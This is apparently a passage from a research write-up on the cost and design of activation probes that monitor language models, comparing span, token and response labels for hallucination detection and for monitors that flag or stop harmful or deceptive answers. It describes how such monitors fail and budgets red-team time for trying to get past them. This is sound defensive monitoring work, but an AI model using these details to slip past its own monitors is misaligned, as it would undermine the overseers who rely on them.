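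Even 590 labels would cost under $7 at 1.1 cents each. A developer should therefore spend time listing the kinds of conversation the monitor will be used on, generating some of each, and testing whether a probe trained on one kind works on the others. If it doesn't, the training set needs examples of every kind.

These numbers are for AUROC on balanced test sets, so they could be too low for a monitor that is allowed to interrupt only one harmless conversation in a thousand. More flexible probes may also need more data. In Wu and Wei's comparison, the probe that read every token and layer outperformed the simpler one only after about 9,100 labels, which would still cost only about $100.

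### Short answers and other models' answers

Short trivia answers are much cheaper to label than long answers, because each contains one fact and the correct answer is known. Obeso and colleagues tested whether short answers can replace long ones as training data for linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B. On long answers, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 AUROC below probes trained on long answers, and adding more short answers did not close the gap. When tested on short answers, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below those trained on short ones.

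Length may not be the only reason. The researchers sampled five answers to each trivia question and kept only questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. The short training data therefore had no borderline cases, whereas a long answer can contain many facts that the model gets right only some of the time. Short answers are still a useful addition, since a mixture of long and short gave the best overall results.

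Probes trained on span labels can also transfer to tasks without entities. Obeso and colleagues tested linear probes trained on factual answers on maths problems, rating each solution by its highest token score. The probes had an AUROC of 0.845 for the smaller Llama and 0.864 for the larger, compared with 0.852 and 0.793 for semantic entropy. The probe was no more accurate for the smaller model, but semantic entropy requires generating ten extra solutions and the probe doesn't.

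Reusing another model's annotated answers saves the most. To train a probe on a new model, a developer can run those answers through it, record the activations and keep the labels. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B did almost as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers as on Mistral's own, with AUROC differences within 0.02. Obeso and colleagues have released their annotations, so this takes only some computing time.

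A probe can also monitor text written by a different model, but that text must then also be run through the probe's own model. The probe's AUROC is usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its result on its own model's text. All the probes did worse on larger models' answers. This is a reason to be cautious about reusing old annotations, since a new model may make subtler mistakes than the one that wrote the training text.

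A small number of new annotations can be enough. For each of their three secondary models, Obeso and colleagues annotated 2,000 long answers, which would cost $1,400.

| Probes | Training answers | Linear, AUROC on LongFact | LoRA, AUROC on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three secondary models | 2,000 of the model's own | 0.82–0.85 | 0.87–0.89 |
| Two main models | about 25,000 from all five models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.89–0.90 |

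The main probes did only slightly better with more than 12 times as much data. Because the comparison is between different models, it can't show exactly how much the extra data helped, but it suggests that the benefit of more data falls off quickly after the first 2,000 answers.

### Why span labels don't add up to a response label

A developer who has paid for span labels might expect to get response labels for free, by calling an answer faulty if any of its entities is flagged. This works badly because small error rates accumulate. Obeso and colleagues' annotator wrongly flagged 15.8% of true entities in their audit. If these mistakes are independent, an entirely correct answer with n entities gets at least one false flag with probability

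1 − (1 − 0.158)^n

The chance that the annotator wrongly flags at least one true entity is 58% for 5 entities, 89% for 13 and 97% for 20. To keep this chance below 10% for 20 entities, the annotator could wrongly flag only about 0.5% of true entities.

Counting flags helps identify an incorrect answer only when it has many errors. A correct answer with 20 entities gets 3.2 flags on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6. If one entity is false, the average rises only to 3.8, because the annotator would sometimes have flagged a true entity in its place. If ten are false, the average is 9.6, which is easy to distinguish from 3.2.

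*Max-pooling Network Revisited* used the released annotations and labelled a long answer hallucinated if at least 10% of its entities were marked unsupported. An answer with 14 entities needs only two such marks to meet that threshold. At the audit's error rate, about 67% of entirely correct answers of that length would be labelled hallucinated.

In practice, the annotator's mistakes probably cluster in answers about obscure subjects, so more of the other correct answers would escape false flags. Checking each flagged entity a second time may not help much, because a second search is likely to fail on the same obscure facts. If the two checks were independent, the false-flag rate would fall from 15.8% to 2.5%, and the chance of at least one false flag among 20 true entities would fall from 97% to 40%. It is safer to ask the annotator for a separate verdict on the whole answer while it still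 has the evidence, and to define how much error is acceptable.

### Fine and coarse labels on the same text

Few controlled studies compare label types at equal cost. The closest comparison is in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by Rathi and Radford (2026), though the paper had a different purpose. Rathi and Radford wanted a language model to learn little medicine, so they needed a classifier to find the medical tokens to remove from its training data.

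They trained linear probes on a small model that reads text in both directions, using the same documents with three kinds of label. For the token labels, they chose 600 sparse autoencoder features related to medicine and marked a token as medical if at least two of them were unusually active. They then extended each mark to neighbouring tokens with weaker activity. For the sentence and document labels, Claude Sonnet 4 classified the text, and each token received the label of its sentence or document.

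Probes trained on copied labels were only slightly worse at finding medical tokens than probes trained on token labels. The true difference may be even smaller, because the test labels came from the same sparse autoencoder method as the token labels, which favoured the token-trained probes. Rathi and Radford also used the probes to filter training data for language models with up to 521 million parameters. Token labels again worked slightly better, and the gap grew with model size.

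This is good evidence that copied labels can train a useful token classifier, but medical text is a favourable case. Many words in a medical article are about medicine, so a copied label is often right. In Norling's biography, a copied label would be wrong for 199 out of 200 tokens. The probes could also use text after the token they were classifying, which a streaming probe can't.

Rathi and Radford didn't equalise the costs of token and document labels, and the token labels may have been cheaper. The token labels required language-model calls to describe and sort about 16,000 features, whereas the document labels required a judgement on each of up to 128,000 documents. Fine labels therefore don't have to cost more than coarse ones where suitable features exist.

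On *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of hallucinations by models that use tools, classifiers that scored single tokens did better than those that scored whole spans, both at finding the hallucinated spans and at classifying responses. But this compares what the classifiers score, so it doesn't show whether token labels are worth a higher price.

A direct test would spend the same amount on each kind of label. At the prices above, $700 buys span labels for 1,000 long answers or one verdict each on about 62,000. Training the same type of probe separately on each set, then testing both probes on answers labelled by people, would show which kind of label is the better buy for a given task.

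### Which label for which purpose

| Purpose | Label to buy | Pooling | Test | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request | One per prompt, with harmful and harmless prompts in similar wording | Attention, within short windows if prompts can be long | Recall at a fixed false-positive rate, on prompts from new sources | Reacts to alarming words |
| Reviewing a conversation | One per conversation, from a judge, with a sample checked by people | Mean, softmax or attention over the whole text | Recall at the number of alarms reviewers can read | Misses kinds of case absent from training |
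| Stopping an answer midway | One per exchange for training, plus the first unsafe token for testing | Softmax-weighted windows in training, a moving average in use | Share of complete harmless answers stopped, and tokens shown before the alarm | False alarms build up with length |
| Highlighting doubtful facts | Spans | Span-max in training, none in use | Share of errors highlighted, and false highlights per answer | Flags true but obscure facts |

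For reviewing conversations, the mean suits high stakes better than a single deceptive sentence in a long exchange.

A mixed design, with many coarse labels for training and a few token labels for testing, is most useful when a probe has to stop an answer midway. A probe can learn from thousands of imperfect labels because some of their errors cancel out, and response labels are cheap enough to cover many kinds of conversation. The test needs labels on the right tokens, but a few hundred are enough. Ant Group's team built SingProbe in roughly this way, training it with response labels and testing where in the response it fired. Min and colleagues similarly used cheaper critics for the training data and their most expensive models mainly for the small test sets, although all of their labels were fine-grained.

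The mixed design is a poor fit for detecting invented facts in long answers, because nearly every response label may be 1 and reliable response labels cost almost as much as span labels. For this task, it makes more sense to train on a moderate number of span labels from a model and have people label only the test data.

### Spending $5,000

Suppose a developer has $5,000 for a probe that highlights doubtful facts in a new model's long answers. They could spend it all on the kind of annotation Obeso and colleagues used, or buy fewer of those labels, add some short answers that are cheap to label, and pay people to check the test set.

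Human checking costs about $23 per answer if each answer has 14 entities, each entity takes two minutes to look up, and two people, each paid $25 an hour, check every answer.

| | All model-made span labels | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Long training answers with span labels | 6,400 ($4,480) | 2,000 ($1,400) |
| Short training answers with one label each | none | 3,000 ($30) |
| Test answers | 740, labelled by the same model ($520) | 100, checked by two people ($2,330) |
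| Left over | nothing | $1,240 |

The mixed option is probably better. Judging by the secondary models' results, the 4,400 extra training answers might raise the AUROC by 0.01 or 0.02. The released annotations are also free to use with either option, which makes the extra answers even less valuable. But the first option has no independent test, so any mistakes the probe learned from the annotator would count as successes.

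If one entity in five is false, the 100 human-checked answers contain about 280 errors, more than the roughly 200 needed for a useful estimate. The remaining $1,240 would pay for about 1,770 more annotated answers. These may be most useful after the next update to the model.

The estimate for human checking is the least certain. If the developer had to reject work at the rate *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* reports, those 100 answers would cost about $5,300, more than the entire budget. The developer could find out early whether the rejection rate is that high by running a paid trial with ten answers for about $230.

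For a monitor that stops harmful answers, the same $5,000 buys much more. Labelling each of 20,000 exchanges once costs about $220, and another $110 covers 10,000 harmless answers for setting the threshold. If two people each need three minutes to mark where an answer becomes unsafe, 500 test answers cost $1,250. At the same wage, the remaining $3,420 would pay for about 137 hours of trying to get past the monitor and collecting harmless text on sensitive subjects.
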